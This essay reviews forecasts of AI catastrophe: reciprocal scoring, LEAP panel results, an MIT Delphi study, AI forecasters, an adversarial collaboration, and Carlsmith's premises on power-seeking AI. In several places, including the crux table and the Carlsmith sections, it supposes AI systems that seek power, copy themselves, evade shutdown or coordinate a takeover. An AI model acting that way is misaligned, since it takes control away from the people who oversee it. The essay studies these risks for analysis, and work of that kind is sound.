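Forecasting tournaments give people a reason to be accurate and time to think. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* presents the results of the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI and other possible threats to humanity. Over four stages, they made forecasts, wrote down their reasons, and discussed and revised them in teams. The tournament offered prizes for reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

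In an ordinary forecasting tournament, the organisers wait for the outcome and reward whoever came closest. A common penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the event happens, a forecast of 70% gets a penalty of (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, and a forecast of 20% gets 0.64. This method doesn't work for human extinction by 2100, because the prizes would arrive decades late or nobody would be alive to collect them.

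The institute instead used reciprocal scoring, which scores forecasts against other forecasters' answers rather than the outcome. Each person predicts the median answer, m, of a group of forecasters, and a prediction q gets a penalty that grows with its distance from m, such as (q − m)². The organisers can calculate the penalty as soon as everyone has answered. The method is still meant to reward careful thinking about the event. A forecaster who can't see the others' answers, but expects them to study the same evidence seriously, has to study it seriously too to predict their median.

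The rule's weakness is that it rewards agreement whether or not the group is right. A forecaster who has good private reasons to believe the probability is 20%, but expects the group's median to be 1%, does best by submitting 1%. Forecasters can also converge on a number simply because it is well known. The tournament's background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%.

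The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The gap was far wider in the Forecasting Research Institute's later adversarial collaboration, which chose people because they disagreed, with estimates of 0.12% and 20% for existential catastrophe. Among the original superforecasters, the fifth who best predicted other people's answers gave a lower median for extinction, 0.088%. Better reasoners may worry less about AI, or people whose own views are near the middle may find the middle easier to guess. Skill at predicting others' answers, which is called reciprocal scoring, does go with accuracy on short-range questions, but nobody has been able to check whether it helps with questions about 2100.

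The 0.38% also combines doubts about danger with doubts about whether the technology will arrive. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100, and about 1% on the supposition that AGI or transformative AI arrives by 2070. If one person held both views, that person could give at most a 22.5% chance to the technology arriving by then, since

P(extinction) ≥ P(arrival) × P(extinction | arrival)

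The 22.5% is only a rough guide, because the 1% is rounded and a group's median forecasts need not be consistent with one another, even if each member's forecasts are. But it suggests that the superforecasters' risk estimates were low largely because they expected slow progress. Their forecasts of AI progress have been poor so far. Their median forecast for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, while the experts' was $65 million. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in early 2023, seems to have cost about $60 million to train.

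Some participants were unimpressed by the discussion. One recalled that only about a third of his group took part. Another saw people give an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is logically inconsistent. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, thought the organisers should have concentrated the debate on a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability, instead of spreading it over 59 questions. The experts and superforecasters also came from different circles, as 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

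### Standing panels

The tournament's forecasts were final on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they could not take it into account. A standing panel avoids this problem by asking the same people new questions over time. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in June 2025 and will run through 2028. It has more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and AI company staff, as well as 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

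The panel's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked for the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which over a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the answers separately for two scenarios. If progress is slow, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. If it is rapid, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then. These are the median expert's probabilities:

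| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The experts' estimate for 2100 is therefore five times higher if progress is rapid than if it is slow. Asking for a separate estimate at each speed helps show how much of the disagreement comes from different expectations about progress. Two people who both say "2% if slow, 10% if rapid" could give very different overall figures because they expect different rates of progress by 2030. A survey that asked only for the overall figure would make them appear to disagree about the danger.

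The experts also gave a 15% probability for a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100 in the rapid scenario. The institute calculated the share of the total risk that each expert attributed to AI, and the median share was 67% in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one. In their written reasons, some said they could hardly imagine a future catastrophe in which AI played no part. "An AI-related catastrophe" is therefore a wide category that could include a war between states that both rely on AI.

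The 2% and 10% figures each assume a particular scenario, so to get an overall probability, a reader has to weight the risk in each scenario by how likely that scenario is. LEAP's first report appeared to supply these weights. It said the average expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance, leaving 49% for a moderate scenario in between. If the risk in the moderate scenario is between 2% and 10%, these weights put the overall risk by 2100 between about 4% and 8%.

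But the 23% was the predicted share of LEAP's panellists who would, in December 2030, choose rapid progress from three scenarios as the best match for the state of AI. This differs from the first report's description because the best match may still be a poor one, and because a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win.

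To see how much this matters, let r be an expert's probability that progress really will be rapid. Let s₁ be the share of panellists who would choose "rapid" if it is, and s₀ the share who would choose it if it isn't. The expected share is:

r × s₁ + (1 − r) × s₀

If all the panellists will be right, s₁ is 1 and s₀ is 0, and the expected share equals r. Otherwise, an expected share of 23% is consistent with quite different values of r. If s₁ is 60%, for example, r is 18% when s₀ is 15% and 33% when s₀ is 5%. Readers on a forum pointed out the problem in November 2025, and the institute corrected its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The correction was right, so the weights from LEAP's first report can't be used to combine the two conditional figures into one.

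Wave 9 also included a question about much smaller disasters, in which an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. The superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than the experts here, although superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had been much less worried than the experts about extinction. Questions like this one should let people judge sooner whose forecasts deserve trust.

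### Delphi rounds

In a Delphi study, experts rate each risk anonymously, see how the others reasoned, and revise their answers, usually over several rounds. Nobody scores the answers. Anonymity lets a junior researcher disagree with a famous one without repercussions. The method can correct a mistake that some of the experts notice, but not one that they all share.

A group at MIT used it in late 2025, over three rounds, with 272 experts from 37 countries. Each expert divided their probability for each of 24 risks among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by late 2030. When the experts assumed cost-effective measures to reduce the risks, they still put five above 10% and all 24 above 5%, according to the Australian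 trade magazine IDM.

This looks far more alarming than LEAP's result, in which the median expert gave 1% by 2030 even with rapid progress, but the MIT study had a much lower threshold. Its catastrophes begin at a million deaths, whereas LEAP's threshold of 10% of humanity is more than 800 million people. Large financial losses or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy would also count, even if nobody died. IDM gives the threshold for losses as $100 billion, but on the paper's own scale the level below catastrophe ends at $10 billion, which a single bad hurricane can exceed.

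The gap is wider because the MIT figures are means and LEAP's are medians. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the mean was more than three times the median, so a mean of 10% may correspond to a median of only a few per cent.

The 18 probabilities also can't be combined as if the risks were independent, because the categories overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could fall under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", so one event could count twice. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. The paper describes its figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies.

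One of the MIT experts came close to discussing AI systems acting together, commenting that no one would know what was going on if 100 or 200 linked agents were running in the United States, Europe and Asia. But this concern was about oversight, and the expert did not give a probability.

| Exercise | Outcome | By | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No date | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
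| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | Medians 0.38% (superforecasters), 3% (AI experts) |
| LEAP, May–June 2026 | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | Medians 2% (slow progress), 10% (rapid) |
| MIT Delphi, late 2025 | A million deaths, or very large financial or social harm | Late 2030 | Means of at least 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

Three of the four results include a figure of 10%, each for a different event and period. Someone who says "experts put the risk at 10%" could be citing any of the three.

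### AI systems as forecasters

An AI forecaster is usually a general-purpose model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that guides it through a long research process. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial of one from the company FutureSearch. The system was asked how likely it was that US respiratory infections would halve by 2040. It started three sub-agents, read 16 websites within two minutes, and after five minutes answered 7%, with a list of the obstacles it had found.

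AI systems have become good at ordinary forecasting questions. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, its standard test, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). The article's author, who works with an AI forecasting company, adds that the agents still sometimes misapply probability and can be too confident in their reasoning.

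The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a 2026 project that involves the psychologist Philip Tetlock, asks AI forecasters about disasters caused by AI, ranging from a thousand deaths to the deaths of 10% of the world's population. The economist Tim Harford reported in the Financial Times in September 2026 that the project put the chance of the largest disaster at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050, and the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%. Like LEAP, the project includes smaller disasters because people can observe whether they happen and because they might provide evidence about larger ones.

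Its figures are consistent with those of LEAP's human experts, who gave between 1% and 5% for 2050, depending on the speed of progress. This may not be independent confirmation, because AI forecasters are trained on human writing and can look up published forecasts, so their figures may be based on the experts' own.

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general AI Impacts question, word for word. The models had no web access and were not run inside a forecasting program. Their median answer was 10.0%. The middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers who answered the same question in 2023.

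Agreement among 241 forecasters would be impressive if they had made their errors independently. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of ρ, then n of them are worth only as much as this number of independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The 241 models are equivalent to about 10 independent ones if their correlation is 0.1, and to about 2 if it is 0.5. Nobody has measured the correlation for this question, but it is probably high because the models share much of their training data and developers train them in similar ways. Kauk found that 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and concluded that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments. In terms of Bayes' rule, if the models would output about 10% whether the real danger was large or small, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and their answers shouldn't change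 anyone's estimate much.

Two of the findings don't look like pure repetition. Models that cost more to use, which tend to be more capable, gave higher answers, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Longer reasoning barely changed the models' best guesses but raised the top of their ranges. Both findings could reflect some understanding of what AI systems can do, or just greater familiarity with what people have written about AI risk. Kauk suggests that it could help to train models without the published estimates and check whether they still give similar answers.

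The same study was unusual in asking for the most likely cause. The models chose loss of control over AI in 88% of answers, ahead of competitive pressure, accidents within organisations, and malicious use. Multiplying 10% by 88% wouldn't give the probability of a catastrophe from loss of control, because a model would have chosen this cause even if it had rated it only slightly more likely than the others. The category also included systems that pursue badly specified goals to extremes or drift from their original goals, as well as systems that seek power, so it doesn't isolate a takeover attempt, let alone a coordinated one.

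Human forecasts are not fully independent either. Participants in the Persuasion Tournament had read earlier estimates, and some reportedly copied the structure of Joe Carlsmith's calculation and put in their own numbers. The human answers at least differed widely, which suggests that participants drew on more than one source.

The most useful questions for estimating the chance of a takeover attempt would be conditional, such as how likely an attempt is if capable misaligned systems exist. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasters about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand the idea of a conditional. The institute's experts thought that the AI forecasters had since improved but were still worse than the best superforecasters, and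 a new test was under way.

Even a perfect answer to a conditional question may not show what causes what. Takeover attempts might be more likely in worlds where governments have passed strict AI laws because frightening incidents led to both. Finding out whether the laws help requires comparing worlds that differ only in the laws. The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game, to study how well AI forecasters can make such comparisons. Researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing, and watch what happens.

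Human and AI forecasters have both been unusually bad at predicting AI progress. Astral Codex Ten reports that the best of them have underestimated it every year, and that in the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance of AI solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous open problems in mathematics, within the year. Some experts don't find this strange, because AI achievements tend to come together, so a run of surprises may amount to one large error, and because events that a good forecaster gives a 5% chance still happen 5% of the time. Others suspect that the usual method of starting from a base rate and adjusting a little works badly for AI. If they are right, the low estimates of catastrophe are suspect too, because LEAP's experts thought the danger was five times greater with rapid progress than with slow progress. Telling an AI forecaster to assume rapid progress doesn't solve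 the problem, because the institute's experts said that it then raises its estimates on every AI question without really working out the consequences.

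## Why do informed people disagree so widely?

The 2022 tournament had 59 questions, so its experts and superforecasters may have disagreed about AI only because they spent too little time on it. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Twenty-two people spent eight weeks on the single question of whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025) is the peer-reviewed version.

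The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts, all of whom had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field well. The team looked for people likely to put that probability above 10%, and found them through a wide search and through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. Because the team selected participants for their differing views, the large gap between the groups doesn't show how common either view is.

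The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other group and had to summarise what that person believed. By the end, each group could list the other's best arguments much as the other group would have. The sceptics' main points were that killing everyone is hard, that many things would have to go wrong before 2100, and that the case for danger rests on theory. The concerned group replied that nobody knows how to align a very capable system, that progress is fast, and that competition makes developers careless.

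Hardly anyone's forecast changed much. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. The final forecasts ranged from 0.0001% to 2% among the sceptics and from 2.4% to 55% among the concerned, so the two groups still didn't overlap. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them gave the growing response to AI from governments and the public as the reason. Another had shifted some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that falls short of one, which doesn't make a takeover attempt less likely.

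It isn't unusual for beliefs to change so little. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in such projects whether anyone's beliefs had changed. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated.

### The search for a crux

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their estimates substantially, that would resolve by 2030. They and the team came up with about 250 ideas. Participants then spent about ten minutes each on 33 of the best, and about an hour each on four more carefully worded questions. They gave the probability of each event and their estimate of existential catastrophe if it happened. The team worked out the remaining estimate from this rule:

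P(catastrophe) = P(event) × P(catastrophe | event) + P(no event) × P(catastrophe | no event)

For example, suppose Alice puts the probability of catastrophe at 20%, and the probability that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown at 35%. If seeing this would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28%, not seeing it by 2030 must lower her estimate to 15.7%. The rule also means that a sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance that their estimate will be 1% or higher by 2030.

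These are the group medians for six of the questions. Before considering any of them, the median estimates of catastrophe were 25% and 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Chance (concerned) | Chance (sceptics) | Catastrophe if it happens (concerned) | Catastrophe if it happens (sceptics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
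| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Median superforecaster gives at least 5% for extinction from AI | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Two major powers declare war and fight for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| Developers try to shut down a costly system for seeking power | 30% | 5% | 30% | 0.2% |
| Most people who have thought carefully about alignment accept a theoretical solution | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |

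The top row shows the study's best crux for bringing the groups together, which concerns the findings of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or of a similar group. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of only about 5%.

For each group, the most informative question was whether the people it already trusted would change their minds. This can be sensible, since a trusted person who changes their mind has probably seen new evidence, but it doesn't tell the other side what evidence would be persuasive. The median sceptic wouldn't have changed their estimate at all if the alignment researchers had halved theirs. Some popular topics were useless as cruxes for both groups, including whether US growth would exceed 4% a year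 and whether the government would require testing before release.

The question about shutting down a power-seeking system is the closest to a takeover attempt, and the groups' estimates on it differ by a factor of six. Their estimates for existential catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 160 at the end of the study.

The medians are also unstable, with only eleven people on each side. One question supposed that AI systems cause two separate disasters, the second deadlier than the first. Among concerned participants, the median probability of catastrophe given these disasters was 37% in ten-minute answers, which was higher than before, but 17% on the more careful version, which was lower. People may also picture different events when they read the same words. A worried person who reads that an AI system has resisted being shut down may imagine it defying a government, while a sceptic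 may imagine something that only technically counts.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups agreed more about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at the thinking involved in over 95% of economically relevant fields. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, the loss of half the population, or very low human well-being. They disagreed mainly about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force deciding the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

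The thousand-year question allowed more time and counted more outcomes. Another question changed only the outcome, asking whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The groups' medians were 32% and 1%, closer than on existential catastrophe but still far apart. Most of the agreement on the thousand-year question therefore probably comes from the extra time, though some may come from counting low well-being.

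Many of the sceptics also thought their own estimates were worryingly high. One said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of losing most of humanity.

### Do the sceptics just need to hear the arguments?

Some evidence suggests that people worry less because they know less about the subject. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning and found that 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. (His abstract gives an incompatible figure, with just 21% having heard of it.) The people who knew least about such ideas were the least concerned.

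But a person who finds the danger implausible has little reason to read about it, so the lack of concern may have come first. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. The adversarial collaboration is a better test because it gave the arguments to people who doubted them. After a median of 80 hours, the sceptics' median estimate had risen by 0.02 percentage points.

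Field's survey better shows what the experts disagree about. He asked them to rate their agreement with various statements from 1 to 5. Agreement that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge by themselves in advanced AI averaged 3.71 among safety researchers and 3.35 among academics. Agreement that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly averaged 1.29 and 2.93, respectively. If these answers are typical, the two groups disagree more about whether humans can stop AI systems from gaining control than about whether the systems will try. The sample included at most about ten safety researchers, so this is only weak evidence.

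Self-selection affects which numbers get published. The Harvard audience that averaged 50.5% had come to hear about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The speaker, Nate Soares, co-wrote both the book and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which reports the survey. Among the 89 people (of about 180 present) whose answers the researchers could match, the median answer was in the 40–60% range before the event and the 60–80% range after it. The question was conditional on AI companies proceeding "largely unimpeded", so the answers are not overall forecasts.

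Before the talk and discussion, which lasted about an hour, people who knew more about the subject gave about the same estimates as people who knew less. This counts against the idea that worry comes from exposure, at least among people who choose to spend an evening on the subject. Of the fifteen people who had known only a little, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, with an average rise of 12 percentage points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. An hour of argument can apparently persuade people who haven't yet formed a view, or make them feel they ought to report a higher number, but it had little effect on people who already knew the debate.

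People who consider AI dangerous are also more likely to become safety researchers. This selection explains why groups differ, but not how their members formed their views.

### Different priors and different trust in arguments

The two groups had different priors because they started from different reference classes. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived.

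*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a result by the mathematician Robert Aumann about when rational people can disagree. If two perfectly rational people have the same prior, and each knows the other's posterior, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, then their posteriors must be equal. Real people are not perfectly rational, and the assumption that they share a prior is also doubtful. Without a shared prior, the result does not apply.

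Shared evidence can even make the gap look wider. The concerned group's 20% corresponds to odds of 1 to 4, and the sceptics' 0.12% to odds of about 1 to 832, so their odds differ by a factor of 208. If both groups agree that a new piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio of 10, the concerned group moves from 20% to 71% and the sceptics from 0.12% to 1.2%. The gap grows from 20 percentage points to 70, although the ratio between their odds is unchanged.

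The sceptics also tended to doubt that theoretical arguments with many steps are useful for forecasting, while the concerned group was more willing to give them weight. But distrust alone can't explain an estimate of 0.12%. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 50% if the case for danger is sound and 0.05% otherwise. Someone who thinks the case is 40% likely to be sound should then estimate about 20%. To reach 0.12%, they would have to think the case had only about a 1 in 700 chance of being sound. Even a 5% chance would produce an estimate of about 2.5%, higher than any sceptic's final forecast.

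The sceptics must therefore also have doubted that catastrophe would follow by 2100 even if much of the theory was right. Their answer to the METR question supports this. Even if evaluators confirmed one of the main worries by showing that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown, the median sceptic would put the probability of catastrophe at only 1%. That fits their expectation that AI will take centuries to displace humans, and their belief that killing everyone is hard.

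### What a good forecasting record shows

Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters with strong records, but nobody knows how much of that accuracy remains over 75 years. Most research on human forecasting covers geopolitical questions that resolve within two years. In one large comparison that Rosenberg and colleagues cite, the average question was open for 214 days. They also cite a study in which experts beat simple extrapolation on some questions over 25 years, though the experts were much less accurate than over two years.

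Short-range records are also weak evidence of how well a forecaster estimates very small probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.1% to each of 100 unrelated events whose true chance is 1%. There is a 37% chance that none of them happens and the forecaster looks perfect. It would take about 300 such questions, with none of the events happening, to provide strong evidence against a true chance of 1%. The error also has little effect on the squared penalty used in ordinary tournaments. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 0.1% gets a penalty of 0.000001 and a forecast of 2% gets 0.0004, both negligible next to the penalties on ordinary questions. A forecaster can therefore rank first with tail estimates that are wrong by a factor of ten.

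The superforecasters' record on AI is worse than the experts'. In the tournament, the superforecasters expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025. Both groups predicted slower progress than occurred, which is a reason to doubt the sceptics' late dates but not enough to show that the concerned group is right about the danger.

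### One expert over three years

One person's estimates can seem to vary widely, as Paul Christiano's do. He helped invent the training of chatbots on human feedback, founded the Alignment Research Center, and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. He was one of the five alignment researchers named in the concerned group's favourite crux.

In 2023 Paul Christiano put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* splits this into 15% for a takeover by AI systems that humans build and 7% for a later takeover by systems that AI builds. He gave 11% for most humans dying because of a takeover within ten years of AI making human labour obsolete, and 46% for humanity irreversibly spoiling its future in some way within the same period.

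In September 2026 he put the probability of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). In November he spoke of even odds, in lectures that appear in full in Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026).

| When | Event | Condition | Period | Estimate |
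|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI takeover | Realistic efforts to prevent it | No fixed date | 22% |
| September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control | None | One year | 4% |
| September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control | None | Three years | 15% |
| November 2026 | AI takeover | Development on the fastest, easiest path | Not stated | About 50% |

The coin-flip estimate applies only if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can, which Christiano didn't expect them to do. He hoped the real probability was much lower, though he called the risk "exceptionally high" even with realistic policy responses. The November figure is compatible with the September ones. For example, if he gave the fastest path a 20% chance, and the risk over three years was 50% on that path and about 6% otherwise, the total would be 15%. In an online discussion of his 2023 figures, he had already suggested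 about 50% for a takeover if nobody made any policy effort to avoid one.

Although lower than the 22%, the 15% reflects much greater short-term worry because it covers only three years. In *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave Christiano's earlier timelines for very powerful AI as 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. If the chance of takeover was 22% whenever such AI arrived, those timelines imply about a 3% chance of a takeover by 2030. On that rough calculation, his estimate for the next few years had risen four- or fivefold.

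The two September figures also imply that the risk rises from year to year. A constant 4% a year would give:

1 − 0.96³ = 11.5%

To reach 15% after a first year at 4%, the risk in the second and third years must average about 5.9% a year. This fits his remark in November that much of the danger lies further out. But the difference between 11.5% and 15% is small for numbers he called expressions of subjective belief. In the lecture, he said there was no quantitative model or reference class to produce such a number.

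Infobae reports that over two months that autumn, he raised his estimate of the probability of sustained acceleration in AI progress from 50% to about two-thirds, based on data in which he had little confidence. Even if all the danger came from such acceleration, that change would raise his three-year figure only from 15% to 20%, far short of 50%.

Another of his November figures is even easier to misread. The blog post *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Patel's summary that, if nothing slows down, there is a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. This figure estimates what AI will be able to do. To get the probability of a takeover attempt, we would also need the probability that such a system is misaligned and tries.

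Other well-known estimates need the same care. Field cites estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, at 99%, and the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, at effectively zero. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety testing team at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at over 10%. Antena 3, a Romanian broadcaster, reports that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called 10% not unreasonable, while the researcher Gary Marcus saw no credible short-term scenario for extinction. Hinton's own estimate in December 2024 was 10% to 20% within thirty years, according to La Nouvelle Tribune (2026). A steady risk of 10% a decade would come to 27% over thirty years, which is above that range, so either he had become more worried, he expected most of the danger early, or he was only calling someone else's view reasonable.

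### Can the estimates be averaged?

A reader who can't decide between the concerned group and the sceptics might average their estimates. The arithmetic mean of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. The geometric mean of their odds, 1 to 4 and 1 to 832, is about 1 to 58, or a probability of 1.7%. The choice of average changes the answer by a factor of about six.

As with base rates, the arithmetic mean suits competing views, and the geometric mean suits noisy readings of the same evidence. The geometric mean also gives the same result whether the groups update before or after the reader combines their estimates. If both groups accept new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10, the combined estimate rises from 1.7% to 14.8% either way. The arithmetic mean gives 53% if the reader combines first and 36% if the groups update first, unless the reader also gives more weight to the group that found the evidence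 less surprising.

Neither average works when people hold separate evidence. If two detectives both start at 50% and independent clues lead each of them to 80%, the clues together justify 94% (odds of 16 to 1), but either average would give 80%. The participants in the adversarial collaboration were not in this position, because they had spent eight weeks sharing their reasons.

The arithmetic mean seems the better choice here, because the groups understood each other's arguments and still held competing views of how the world works. But the sceptics' exact number then hardly matters. Whether they say 0.12% or 0.0001%, the mean is about 20% multiplied by the weight the reader gives the concerned group. Equal weights would give 10%, and trusting the sceptics nine times as much would give 2.1%. Readers can't get these weights from the study, which had eleven people on each side only because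 the team recruited them that way.

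## What happens when the argument is split into steps and multiplied?

Decomposition splits an AI takeover into steps, gives each step a probability assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies the probabilities. This shows which part of the argument a person doubts, which a single overall figure doesn't. Carlsmith (2021) did this with six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, and many people have since given their own probabilities for them. He set the deadline at 2070 so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right.

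### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument is about APS systems (advanced, planning and strategically aware). They beat the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion, and they understand fairly accurately what gaining and keeping power over humans would achieve.

These are the premises, with his probabilities and his main reasons:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build APS systems: 65%. This is his own forecast of AI progress, and he invites readers to replace it with theirs.
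2. There will be strong incentives to build them: 80%. Planning and strategic awareness look useful for many jobs, but collections of narrower tools might do those jobs just as well.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy: 40%. Developers can't directly control the objectives of a system they train. But training against visible power-seeking might go a long way, and it isn't clear how often a system would manage to pretend to be safe.
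4. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended ways, doing over a trillion dollars of damage between them: 65%. He expects smaller incidents to come first, which gives people a chance to respond, and developers have strong reasons to avoid mistakes on this scale. But some developers will be less careful than others.
5. This power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity: 40%. A trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, a long way short of losing control of everything.
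6. The disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe: 95%. He admits that he hasn't thought about this one very much.

Multiplied together, they give:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

This is his published estimate of about 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that involve power-seeking AI but don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

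He describes the numbers as unstable, and modest changes to each one compound into a large change in the total. Cutting each of his six probabilities by a fifth, for example from 65% to 52%, lowers the total from 5.1% to 1.3%. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

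### The part closest to a takeover attempt

The first four premises are the nearest his argument comes to a takeover attempt. They multiply to:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 0.135

So his 2021 figures imply a 13.5% chance that misaligned systems will seek power and do at least a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. Anyone who now considers the first two premises certain but keeps his estimates for the next two would get 26%.

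This event only partly overlaps with a takeover attempt. An attempt that engineers shut down within hours would cost far less than a trillion dollars, and the fourth premise excludes undeployed systems. Thousands of systems could also together cause a trillion dollars in damage by stealing money and computing power, without any of them aiming for decisive control. Participants in a later workshop found the trillion-dollar stage a poor fit for some scenarios, such as a quiet coup that relies mostly on manipulation and economic pressure.

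None of the premises requires coordination either. Carlsmith thinks copies of a misaligned system might coordinate much better than groups of humans, and he can imagine systems with quite different objectives working together against people. But he adds up the damage from all misaligned systems, whether they cooperate or not. To turn his 13.5% into a probability of a coordinated attempt, a reader would have to correct for the mismatch in definitions and then estimate how likely several systems are to act together.

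His 2022 revision doesn't help much here, because the note gives no new figures for the separate premises. Raising only the third premise from 40% to 78% would bring the total to 10% and the product of the first four to 26%. Raising only the fifth premise by the same amount would also bring the total to 10%, but the product of the first four would stay at 13.5%. The doubling could therefore mean that he expected more power-seeking, or only that he was less confident in people's ability to stop it.

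### What other people answered

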